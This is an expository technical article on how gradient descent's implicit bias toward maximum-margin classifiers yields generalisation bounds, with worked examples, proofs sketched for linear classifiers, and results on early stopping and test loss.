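# Generalisation bounds from the margin maximisation of gradient descent

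## Background: margins, test error and the argument in outline

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on a classifier's test error, which is how often it errs on data outside its training set. One family of such bounds rests on a property of gradient descent, the standard method for training linear classifiers and neural networks. With the usual losses, gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters after it has fitted every training example, and their direction slowly tends towards one in which the training examples lie well clear of the decision boundary. This tendency is called the algorithm's implicit bias, because no explicit penalty enforces it. Statisticians have known since the 1990s that a classifier with a large clearance, or margin, can have low test error even if it has far more parameters than training examples. Combining these two facts gives a bound for the classifiers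 that gradient descent finds.

### Classifiers, losses and gradient descent

In binary classification, each example is an input x, a vector of d numbers, with a label y equal to +1 or −1. A classifier with parameters θ computes a real number f(θ; x), whose sign is the predicted label. For a linear classifier, the parameters form a weight vector w, and f is the inner product w·x. The training set holds n independent examples from one unknown distribution. Training error is the fraction of these examples that the classifier misclassifies, and test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution.

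The product q = y f(θ; x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right, so training minimises a loss that falls as q grows. The two losses that matter here are the exponential loss, exp(−q), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−q)), which are nearly equal when q is large. The training loss is the sum of the loss over all n examples. Gradient descent lowers it by repeating the step

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

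where L is the training loss and η the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves continuously with velocity −∇L(θ). Many proofs are easier for the flow.

Data are separable if some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, test whether training has found such a setting by checking whether the total exponential loss is below 1. If it is, every term is below 1, so every q is positive and every example is classified correctly. The same reasoning works for the logistic loss with the threshold ln 2.

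Neither loss reaches zero at any finite q. Doubling the weights of a linear classifier that separates the data doubles every q and lowers the loss, but it changes no prediction because predictions depend only on the direction of the weights. Gradient descent can therefore always lower the loss by increasing the norm of the weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes late training as a phase in which the norm of the weights grows while their direction slowly rotates.

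### Why a perfect fit does not settle the test error

Zero training error is good evidence of low test error when the classifier has little freedom to fit arbitrary data, but large networks have a great deal of freedom. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers once on the true labels and once on random labels. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times, with the same optimiser settings. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels (without data augmentation or weight decay) and 9.78% with the random ones, which is chance level. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

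They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The construction projects the inputs onto a line where they take n different values, then gives each hidden neuron a threshold just below one of those values. The first neuron is active on all the points, the next on all but one, and so on, so the matrix of neuron outputs is triangular with a positive diagonal. The matrix is therefore invertible, which means that for any set of labels there are output weights that fit them.

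Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the random-label runs also count against the explanation that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, since in those runs the algorithm itself reached functions that fit noise. Uniform stability, the largest change in the loss that replacing one training example can cause, does not explain the difference between the runs either. As Zhang and colleagues observe, it does not depend on the labels, so it takes the same value for true and random labels. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) adds that on separable data, changing one example can move the selected separator considerably while leaving its margin about as large, so an unstable procedure may still generalise well.

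The architecture, the algorithm and the training error are the same in both runs, so a useful bound has to depend on something else that differs between them. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a remark by the theorist Mikhail Belkin that the experiment does not rule out bounds that use the data, including margin bounds.

### Margin and normalised margin

The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of y f(θ; x) over the training set. It is positive when the classifier gets every training example right. Taken alone it is of little use, because enlarging the parameters enlarges it. The remedy is available for homogeneous networks, those whose output is multiplied by c to the power L when all the parameters are multiplied by c > 0. A linear classifier is homogeneous with L = 1. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers by zero, are homogeneous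 once they have no bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. The normalised margin is the margin after the parameters are rescaled to unit norm:

normalised margin = margin / ‖θ‖ᴸ.

For a linear classifier this is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

A small ReLU network shows the difference. Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and the output

f(θ; x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x),

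with w₁ = (1, 0), a₁ = 1, w₂ = (0, 1) and a₂ = −1. The squared norm of all six parameters is 4. On the example x = (3, 1) with label +1 the output is 3 − 1 = 2, so y f = 2. On x = (1, 2) with label −1 the output is 1 − 2 = −1, so y f = 1. The margin is 1 and the normalised margin is 1/4. Now double every parameter. The outputs become 8 and −4, the margin rises to 4, the squared norm rises to 16, and the normalised margin is still 1/4. This network is homogeneous with L = 2.

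A change of direction does alter the normalised margin. If we multiply w₁ and a₁ by √(6/7), and w₂ and a₂ by √(8/7), the squared norm stays at 4, but the first neuron contributes 6/7 of its former output and the second 8/7. Both examples then have y f = 10/7, and the normalised margin is 5/14, or about 0.36. Both networks have the same norm and classify every training example correctly, but the second network's boundary is farther from the example that was closest to the first network's boundary.

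A max-margin classifier is one with the largest normalised margin on the training set, for a stated norm and class of functions. We can fix the norm at 1 and maximise the margin or, equivalently, fix the margin at 1 and minimise the norm. We will use the second form in the statistical argument. If a linear classifier has normalised margin γ, the weights that achieve margin 1 have norm 1/γ, so a larger normalised margin is equivalent to a smaller norm.

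### Uniform convergence and complexity

If a classifier is fixed before the data are collected, its training error is an ordinary average over the n examples and is close to its test error when n is large. This reasoning fails for a trained classifier, because the same examples are used both to choose it and to measure its error. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which means proving that training and test error are close for all classifiers in a set simultaneously, and therefore for whichever one the algorithm picks.

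Whether that holds depends on how rich the set is. Rademacher complexity measures the richness by drawing a random sign εᵢ = ±1 for each example and finding the function g in the class that correlates best with the signs:

Rₙ = average over samples and signs of the largest |(1/n) Σ εᵢ g(zᵢ)|,

where zᵢ is the i-th example. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give the theorem that connects this to test error. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap in the class between a sample average and the true average is at most 2Rₙ. It is also at least Rₙ/2 minus a term of order 1/√n. Low complexity is therefore close to necessary for uniform convergence, as well as sufficient. The random-label experiment is almost a direct measurement of this quantity, and for the networks in it Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1, the largest possible. The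 bound for the whole architecture is then vacuous: it is no better than guessing.

Restricting the norm of the weights gives a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters. Consider linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, on inputs of length at most R. For given signs εᵢ, the w that correlates best with them points along the sum Σ εᵢxᵢ, and its correlation is (B/n)‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖. When the signs are random, the cross terms cancel in expectation, so the expected squared length of the sum is Σ‖xᵢ‖². This is at most nR², so the complexity is at most BR/√n. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, state the same fact as a capacity of B² for inputs of unit scale, so the number of examples needed grows with the squared norm of the weights.

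The calculation extends to kernels. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′. It can be evaluated without writing out those vectors, which may have infinitely many entries. A linear classifier on the features can be a very nonlinear function of x, and the estimate BR/√n still applies, with R now the length of the feature vectors.

### The argument in three premises

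The bounds on test error combine three claims.

1. Training drives the classifier to a direction of large normalised margin.
2. Classifiers of bounded norm form a class of low complexity, so a large normalised margin implies low test error.
3. The data admit a large margin in the norm that training controls.

Premise 1 is a fact about optimisation. It concerns one algorithm and one kind of loss, and it holds for any labels that the classifier can fit, including random ones. For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the max-margin classifier. The known results for homogeneous networks are weaker. In general they guarantee only a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a largest margin but may not have the largest margin.

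Premise 2 is a statistical result that holds however the classifier was found. A linear classifier with normalised margin γ has norm 1/γ when scaled to margin 1, so it lies in a class of complexity at most R/(γ√n), and its test error is at most of that order. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) combine the two premises for the linear case: because gradient descent converges to the max-margin solution, which the support vector machine computes directly, the same margin bounds apply to both methods.

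Premise 3 is about the data, and it is where random labels matter. Suppose the labels are random signs εᵢ. The smallest of the n values εᵢ w·xᵢ cannot exceed their average, which for a unit vector w is at most ‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖/n. By the calculation above, the largest attainable normalised margin is then at most R/√n in expectation. Substituting γ = R/√n into the bound R/(γ√n) gives 1, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. Gradient descent still maximises the margin on such data and the complexity estimate is still correct, but no large margin exists. With true labels the margin may be much larger, in which case the same formula gives a real guarantee. At least for linear classifiers, this explains how a single class of functions can fit both kinds of labels but generalise only from the true ones.

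Any analysis of the algorithm, however clever, needs an assumption about the data. Gerbelot and colleagues recall the "no free lunch" theorem. For every learning rule, there is a distribution on which some classifier is perfect but the rule, given m examples, has expected error of at least 1/2 − m/(2|X|), where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Premise 3 is one way to exclude such distributions.

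The other two premises are just as necessary. Without premise 1, a large-margin classifier might exist but training might return a different one that also fits perfectly. Zhang and colleagues note that it is easy to construct solutions that fit the training set and generalise badly. Without premise 2, a large margin would give no reason to expect low test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise many recent accounts of deep learning for claiming that training prefers "simple" functions, such as functions of low norm, without offering a theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to its test error. The margin argument seems less open to this criticism, because it puts the classifier in a class of bounded norm, to which the classical theorems apply. The criticism has more force when labels are noisy. If even the best possible classifier errs at rate p, any classifier with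 zero training error has a gap of at least p between training and test error, and no bound on that gap can fall below p however much data there is.

All three premises must also refer to the same norm, which depends partly on the optimiser. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate's step, has a small "stability constant" in its update rule. According to results reviewed in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam approaches the max-margin direction for the Euclidean norm if this constant is fixed and positive. Without the constant, it maximises the margin for the max-norm, which counts only the largest weight. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) draws a similar distinction for classifiers whose weights form a matrix. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared entries, while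 Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises its updates, maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm if the orthogonalisation is exact. On the same data, the spectral margin is at least as large as the Frobenius margin and can be up to √r times as large, where r is the smaller dimension of the matrix. The larger margin does not by itself give a better guarantee, because the set of matrices with spectral norm at most 1 is also larger than its Frobenius counterpart and has correspondingly higher complexity.

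Comparisons across feature spaces need the same care. Zhang and colleagues fitted the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits exactly with the minimum-norm kernel solution. Its norm rose from about 220 on raw pixels to about 390 after a wavelet transform of the images, yet the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. They concluded that minimum norm is only a small part of the explanation of generalisation. Part of the discrepancy may come from units, since the bound contains the length R of the feature vectors as well as the norm B, and changing the features changes both.

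## Linear classifiers: from gradient descent to a bound

For linear classifiers, we can follow the argument from the training algorithm to a numerical bound. We assume that the data are separable, the classifier is w·x without an intercept, and the loss is logistic or exponential. To keep the formulas short, we multiply every input whose label is −1 by −1 and change its label to +1. The margin of w is then the smallest w·xᵢ.

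### Why gradient descent approaches the support vector machine

The hard-margin support vector machine computes the max-margin classifier as the shortest vector ŵ with margin 1. Its length is 1/γ, where γ is the largest attainable normalised margin. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size, from any starting point, follows

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

For almost every data set, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, and for the rest it grows no faster than ln ln t. Since ŵ ln t grows faster than ρ(t) in both cases, the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

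To see why, first consider the length of w. Let u be any vector that separates the data, so that u·xᵢ > 0 for every input xᵢ. The negative gradient is a sum of the xᵢ with positive coefficients, so its inner product with u is positive, and the gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, which can happen here only if every w·xᵢ goes to infinity, and so the length of w must go to infinity too.

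The direction follows from the shape of the loss. With the exponential loss the negative gradient is

−∇L(w) = Σ exp(−w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Suppose the direction has nearly settled, and two examples lie at distances 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary. When w has length 50, their coefficients are e⁻⁵ and e⁻¹⁰, so the nearer example counts about 150 times as much. At length 100 the ratio is about 22,000. In the limit only the examples of smallest margin, the support vectors, contribute to the updates. The updates also outgrow whatever vector training started from, so the limiting direction is itself a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescaled to margin 1, it satisfies

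ŵ = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ > 0 only where ŵ·xᵢ = 1.

These are the KKT conditions of the support vector machine's optimisation problem. That problem is convex, so any point that satisfies them is the optimum.

The sketch assumes that the direction converges. In the full proof, Soudry and colleagues substitute w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t) into the update rule. Between steps t and t + 1, the term ŵ ln t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the leading part of the gradient step. The remainder changes ρ by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/t, and these changes have a finite sum.

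The norm of w grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks exponentially as w grows. If w = gŵ, every support vector has w·xᵢ = g, so the gradient is proportional to e⁻ᵍ. Up to constants, dg/dt = e⁻ᵍ, which gives g = ln t. The training loss is also proportional to e⁻ᵍ, so it falls like 1/t. The error in direction is the bounded remainder divided by the norm of w, which is about (ln t)/γ, so it shrinks only like 1/ln t. The gap between the current margin and γ shrinks at the same rate. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves 1/ln t.

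The direction error also depends on the number of examples, n. For the exponential loss, Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved that this error is at most of order ln n/ln t, and gave data in the plane that attain this rate. One example is at (0.1, 0) and the other n − 1 are at (0.2, 0.2). The max-margin direction is the first axis, with γ = 0.1. Early in training the n − 1 copies dominate the gradient and push the second weight up to at least ln n − ln 2. The only support vector, (0.1, 0), has a second coordinate of zero, so no later step lowers that weight. With n = 1,000 the second weight is at least 6.2, so when w has length 100 its direction is off by at least 0.062.

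The choice of loss can change the limit, and both the loss and the step size affect the rate of convergence. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018), the limit is still the max-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with polynomial tails. Among the losses for which the paper derives rates, none converges faster than the exponential loss at a fixed step size. Convergence is faster with steps that grow as the gradient shrinks. Nacson and colleagues obtained a margin gap of order ln t/√t this way, and Ji and Telgarsky obtained one of order ln n/t. Ji and Telgarsky's steps grow exponentially, which they remark is rare in practice. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) states the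 max-margin limit for every fixed step size, however large, when the training inputs are linearly independent. If the intercept b is included by adding a constant feature, as is usual, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine leaves b out of the penalty.

The theorem also implies that the test loss can rise while the classifier improves. If the max-margin classifier gets a new example wrong, w·x on that example falls towards −∞ in proportion to ln t, so its logistic loss grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, although their theorem does not strictly apply to it. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The bounds below limit the error rate but not the loss.

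Much of this has roots in boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones. In 1998 Schapire and colleagues explained the success of voting methods by their margins. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss. With small enough steps, it maximises the margin relative to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, but Ji and Telgarsky note that it sometimes fails to do so with its original step sizes. In 2004 Rosset and colleagues added an explicit penalty on the norm to logistic-type losses. They showed that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution's direction approaches the max-margin direction for that norm, whereas gradient descent needs no such penalty.

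### From margin to test error

For the statistical half of the argument, we scale w to length 1 and the inputs to length at most 1. (If the inputs have length up to R, γ/R replaces γ throughout.) For now, we fix a number γ > 0 before looking at the data.

The error count is 1 when w·x ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Because it jumps at zero, a tiny change in w can flip it, so the low complexity of linear functions does not carry over to it. We therefore apply the uniform convergence theorem from the background section to the ramp loss, which has no jump. The ramp loss equals 1 for w·x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at w·x = γ, and stays at 0 for w·x > γ.

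The ramp loss is never smaller than the error count, so its expected value is at least the test error. It is also at most 1, and it is 0 on every example with margin γ or more, so its training average is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ. Call that fraction S. What remains is to limit how far the expected ramp loss can exceed its training average, for all w at once:

1. Linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 have Rademacher complexity at most 1/√n on these inputs, by the calculation in the background section.
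2. The ramp has slope at most 1/γ. By the contraction principle of Ledoux and Talagrand, passing a class of functions through a function of that slope multiplies its complexity by at most 1/γ. (We need the gap in one direction only, so we can drop the absolute value in the definition.)
3. The uniform convergence theorem doubles the result. In expectation, the largest excess over all w is at most 2/(γ√n).
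4. Replacing one training example changes the largest excess by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then keeps it within √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of its expectation, except with probability δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every unit vector w therefore satisfies

test error ≤ S + 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bartlett and Mendelson proved a bound of this form in 2002. If w has margin at least γ on all the training data, S is zero.

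If γ = 0.1, the middle term is 20/√n, which is 0.63 for n = 1,000 and 0.063 for n = 100,000. With δ = 0.05, the last term adds 0.039 and 0.0039 respectively. The bound is vacuous at n = 1,000, and the middle term alone stays above 0.5 until n reaches 1,600. With 100,000 examples, the bound guarantees a test error below 7%, regardless of the input dimension.

The comparison assumes that the margin is still 0.1 after the sample has grown a hundredfold. Adding examples can never raise the largest attainable margin, and a single difficult example can greatly reduce it. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the route from margin to generalisation as one for low-noise, large-margin problems; with noisy labels, stopping training early can do much better. The term S partly addresses this problem by allowing some examples to have margins below γ. If only 1% of 100,000 examples have margin below 0.3,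 we can set γ = 0.3 and count those examples in S. S plus the middle term is then 0.01 + 0.021 = 0.031, half of what the smallest margin gives.

### When training determines the margin

So far we have fixed γ in advance, but the margin of a trained classifier depends on the data. We cannot simply substitute the observed margin for γ, because the 1 − δ guarantee holds for one γ at a time.

To fix this, we prove the bound in advance for each γ in the list 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, allowing the k-th bound to fail with probability δ/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, we round the observed margin down to the nearest value on the list. The resulting bound uses a γ smaller than the observed margin by at most a factor of 2, and its confidence term is slightly larger.

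For an observed margin of 0.1, the nearest lower value on the list is 1/16, and at n = 100,000 the complete bound rises from 0.067 to 0.107. With a finer list, in which neighbouring values differ by a factor of 1.1, the rounded margin is 0.092 and the bound is 0.075. So not knowing the margin in advance loosens the bound only a little, and a finer list loosens it less, until the confidence term starts to matter.

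### From 1/√n to 1/n

For a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training set, the error bound should shrink faster than 1/√n. A fixed classifier with test error p classifies all n training examples correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with zero training error among N fixed in advance has test error at most ln(N/δ)/n. This improves the rate to 1/n, but there are infinitely many linear classifiers, so the argument needs a way to replace them with a finite list.

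Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved such a rate in 1999, showing that every classifier with margin at least γ on all n examples has test error of order ln²n/(γ²n), plus a confidence term of order ln(1/δ)/n. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, reduced ln²n to ln n. Their proof shows that a classifier with margin γ behaves like one in roughly 1/γ² dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor. They project the inputs and the weight vector at random into k dimensions and round the projected weights to a grid. The grid has about eᶜᵏ relevant points for some constant c, so ln N is of order k. The probability that projection and rounding together shift a given example's margin by more than γ/2 falls exponentially in γ²k. Choosing k of order ln n/γ² makes such shifts rare enough, and the bound k/n becomes ln n/(γ²n).

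The framework came from the 1998 boosting paper by Schapire and colleagues. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) uses the same random simplification for weighted votes, preserving margins to within half.

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the remaining gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, every unit vector w and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

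test error ≤ S + c·[ √( S·( ln(e/S)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ],

where c is a constant that does not depend on the data and S is again the fraction of training examples whose margin falls short of γ. Without any such violations, the main term is ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n).

Most of the gain is for classifiers with some violations, where the earlier bound had ln n in place of ln(e/S) under the root. Grønlund and colleagues had added up the errors that rounding causes on the training data and on new data. Larsen and Schalburg observed that rounding disturbs both in nearly the same way, so most of the disturbance cancels in the difference. After a small change to the inputs that gives them all length 1, the chance that rounding disturbs an example depends only on its original margin, so they can control the difference with the same contraction step that we applied to the ramp loss.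 They handle the unknown γ as above, with ranges of margins that double in size.

No bound that depends only on these quantities can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Larsen and Schalburg obtain the matching lower bound from a closer reading of Grønlund and colleagues' proof. For any γ between a constant multiple of 1/√n and a small constant, there is a distribution on which, with constant probability, some classifier has margin at least γ on the whole training set and a test error of order ln(γ²n)/(γ²n). When γ is about 1/√n, the margin we found for random labels, the sharp upper bound is of order 1 and, like the simple bound, gives no guarantee.

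The table shows the main terms for γ = 0.1 and no violations. It omits constants because most of these theorems do not specify them, so the figures show how fast each term falls but are not guarantees.

| Bound | Main term | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | ln²n/(γ²n) | 4.8 | 0.13 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 1/(γ√n) | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Grønlund and colleagues | ln n/(γ²n) | 0.69 | 0.012 |
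| Larsen and Schalburg | ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.33 | 0.0079 |

### What is special about the maximum

The lower bound is for the worst classifier with margin γ, but gradient descent converges to the max-margin classifier, for which an older argument gives a better bound, with no logarithm and no hidden constant. The expected test error after training on n examples equals the expected fraction of n + 1 examples that the classifier gets wrong when each is left out of training in turn. Any example it gets wrong must have a coefficient αᵢ of at least 1/r² in the formula ŵ = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where r is the length of the longest input. The coefficients add up to ‖ŵ‖² = 1/γ², so there are at most r²/γ² such examples. If every sample of n + 1 examples has margin at least γ, the expected test error is at most r²/(γ²(n + 1)). This result goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974. For γ = 0.1 and r = 1, the bound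 is 10% at n = 1,000 and 0.1% at n = 100,000.

A bound on the expected error allows larger errors on some samples. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) states a bound for the support vector machine that holds with probability 1 − δ and is of order r²/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n. The proof relies on the claim that at most r²/γ² training examples change the classifier when removed, which is not always true. With positive examples at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and a negative one at (−1, 0), r²/γ² is 1.01, but removing either positive example tilts the boundary. The bound in expectation is unaffected, because it counts only the examples that the classifier gets wrong when they are left out of training.

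Their parallel result for the Perceptron does not depend on that count. The Perceptron changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. On separable data it makes at most (r² + 1)/γ² mistakes, and the examples it gets wrong determine the final classifier. For γ = 0.1, r = 1 and n = 100,000, Hanneke and Kontorovich's formula gives a test error of at most 0.6% with probability 95%. At n = 1,000 the bound is 97%, which is too weak to be useful.

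This qualifies the role of premise 1. The Perceptron stops as soon as it has separated the data and need not find a large margin, but the limit on its mistakes still gives it a guarantee in terms of the largest margin available. For gradient descent, the guarantee comes from margin maximisation instead. Grønlund and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on γ: for every learning algorithm there is a distribution with large-margin separators on which, with probability at least 1/100, the test error is at least of order 1/(γ²n). Their construction needs enough dimensions. In d dimensions the corresponding lower bound is min(d, 1/γ²)/n, so a margin of 0.1 helps only if the inputs have more than about a hundred coordinates. With fewer coordinates, general bounds for linear classifiers are just as good, although, as *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for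 Halfspaces* (2026) points out, these must also cover separators with arbitrarily small margins.

### Falling short of the maximum margin

Gradient descent never quite reaches ŵ's direction, so in practice we have a classifier with margin (1 − ε)γ. The bounds from uniform convergence cover every classifier with a given margin, so we can simply replace γ with (1 − ε)γ. The term 2/(γ√n) grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). At n = 100,000 and γ = 0.1, it goes from 0.063 to 0.070 for ε = 0.1, and to 0.126 for ε = 0.5. Larsen and Schalburg's term depends on the square of the margin and grows more, by a factor of 1.2 for ε = 0.1 and 3.3 for ε = 0.5. The leave-one-out bound does not extend in this way, because it uses the formula for ŵ.

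A classifier can have nearly the maximum margin and still point in a noticeably different direction from the max-margin classifier. Dohmatob (2020), in *Implicit bias of any algorithm*, proved that a unit vector w with margin (1 − ε)γ lies within 2√ε of the max-margin direction. The KKT conditions give a slightly sharper version. They let us write ŵ = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where the αᵢ add up to 1/γ², and since each w·xᵢ is at least (1 − ε)γ, the cosine of the angle between w and ŵ is at least 1 − ε. A classifier with nine tenths of the maximum margin can therefore be up to 26 degrees from the max-margin direction. In Ji and Telgarsky's example in the plane, a direction error of 0.062 reduces the margin by only 0.2%, so the slow convergence of the direction matters less for the bound on test error than it first appears.

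Ji and Telgarsky also estimate ε directly. For the exponential loss, starting from w = 0 with suitably small steps, the normalised margin at step t is at least γ − (ln n + 1)/‖w(t)‖. This bound reaches (1 − ε)γ when ‖w(t)‖ = (ln n + 1)/(εγ). For n = 100,000 and γ = 0.1, that norm is about 250 for half the maximum margin and 1,250 for nine tenths. At a fixed step size the norm grows only like (ln t)/γ, so this estimate would require about e²⁵ steps for half the margin and e¹²⁵ for nine tenths. With their exponentially growing step sizes, about 2,500 and 12,500 steps are enough. Guarantees for realistic training times at a fixed step size need a different argument, which the next section gives. A constant-factor loss of margin is also not always acceptable, since on some data every bound polynomial in 1/γ fails and only a nearly maximal margin suffices.

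## Stopping before the limit, and noisy labels

So far, the margin argument explains low test error by the direction that gradient descent approaches in the limit, but training stops long before the limit. At a fixed step size, halving the remaining distance to that direction requires squaring the number of steps. Reaching the limit therefore cannot explain why some classifiers already do well after a few thousand steps.

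### Test error after any number of steps

When the data have a true margin, a large margin on most of the training set is enough, and gradient descent gets there fairly quickly. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, assumed that inputs have length at most 1 and that some unit vector has margin at least γ on every example the distribution can produce. Run gradient flow from w = 0 on the average exponential loss over the training set, which we write as L̄. Then, with high probability, the test error at every time T is at most of order

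1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

up to logarithmic factors. Until T reaches n, the first term dominates and the bound falls at the same rate as the guarantee on the training loss. After that it stays at about 1/(γ²n), however long training continues. By the lower bound of Grønlund and colleagues, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The proof is short. As before, we multiply each input by its label.

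1. The loss falls quickly. Every example has inner product at least γ with the max-margin direction, so the gradient of L̄ has length at least γL̄. Gradient flow therefore lowers L̄ at a rate of at least γ²L̄², which gives L̄ ≤ 1/(γ²T).
2. The weights stay short. Let ε be the loss at time T, and let w* be any vector whose loss is at most ε. Because L̄ is convex, the flow never moves away from w* before time T. It starts at distance ‖w*‖, so ‖w(T)‖ ≤ 2‖w*‖. The max-margin direction, scaled to length ln(1/ε)/γ, has loss at most ε, and hence ‖w(T)‖ ≤ 2 ln(1/ε)/γ.
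3. Most examples have a large margin. Since the average loss is ε, at most a fraction p of the examples have loss ε/p or more. All the others have w·x > ln(p/ε). Dividing by the norm of w gives them a normalised margin above (γ/2)(1 − ln(1/p)/ln(1/ε)).
4. A margin bound that allows violations, with p as the fraction S of examples that fall short, converts this into a bound on test error.

If p = √ε, all but a fraction √ε of the examples have margin above γ/4. For γ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, ε is at most 0.0001, so at least 99% of the training examples have margin above 0.025. By comparison, Ji and Telgarsky's estimate required about e²⁵ steps, or 70 billion, for half the maximum margin on every example. Most of the reduction in steps comes from allowing exceptions. To guarantee a margin of even γ/4 on every example when n = 100,000, Shamir's argument requires T to exceed n²/γ², which is 10¹².

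The factor 2 in the second step limits the guaranteed margin to at most γ/2, so this argument cannot establish convergence to the max-margin classifier. It doesn't need to, because it relies on low training loss and short weights instead of margin maximisation. Shamir obtained the same rates for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, although the stochastic result holds only in expectation and for the average of the weight vectors over the run.

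In general, the number of exceptions cannot be much smaller. Suppose most examples are at (1, 0) and a small fraction are at (−1/2, 3γ). The majority examples increase the first weight, which lowers the margins of the minority. Only increasing the second weight can offset this, and each step raises it by at most 3γ times the minority's share of the data. On such data, with the logistic loss and a step size of at most 1, gradient descent still misclassifies about n/(26γ²T) examples after T steps. With n = 100,000 and γ = 0.1, it can need more than 380,000 steps to separate the training set.

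### The test loss

A bound on the error rate leaves open what happens to the loss, which Soudry and colleagues showed must eventually rise if the limiting classifier gets any test example wrong. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, bounded the expected test loss itself. For the logistic loss, it is at most of order

ln²T · (1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n)).

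The two results agree because the rise is slow. If we ignore constants, then for γ = 0.1 and n = 100,000 the second term reaches 1 only when ln T is about 32, or T is about 5 × 10¹³.

The proof relies on stability and does not use the margin of the trained classifier. It compares a run of gradient descent on the full training set with a run that leaves out example i. On a smooth convex loss, applying a small enough gradient step to two points never increases the distance between them, so only the missing example can increase the distance between the runs. At each step it adds at most η/n times the length of its gradient, and for the logistic loss that length is at most the example's loss. Averaged over i, the final distance is therefore at most η/n times the sum of the training losses along the run. This sum is of order ln²T/γ², and the gap between test and training loss is of order ln²T/(γ²n).

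Stability bounds for gradient descent usually grow at least in proportion to T. Here a lower training loss improves stability, so fitting the data better does not conflict with generalising well. Zhang and colleagues objected that uniform stability takes the same value for true and random labels. This bound avoids that objection because it depends on the labels through γ.

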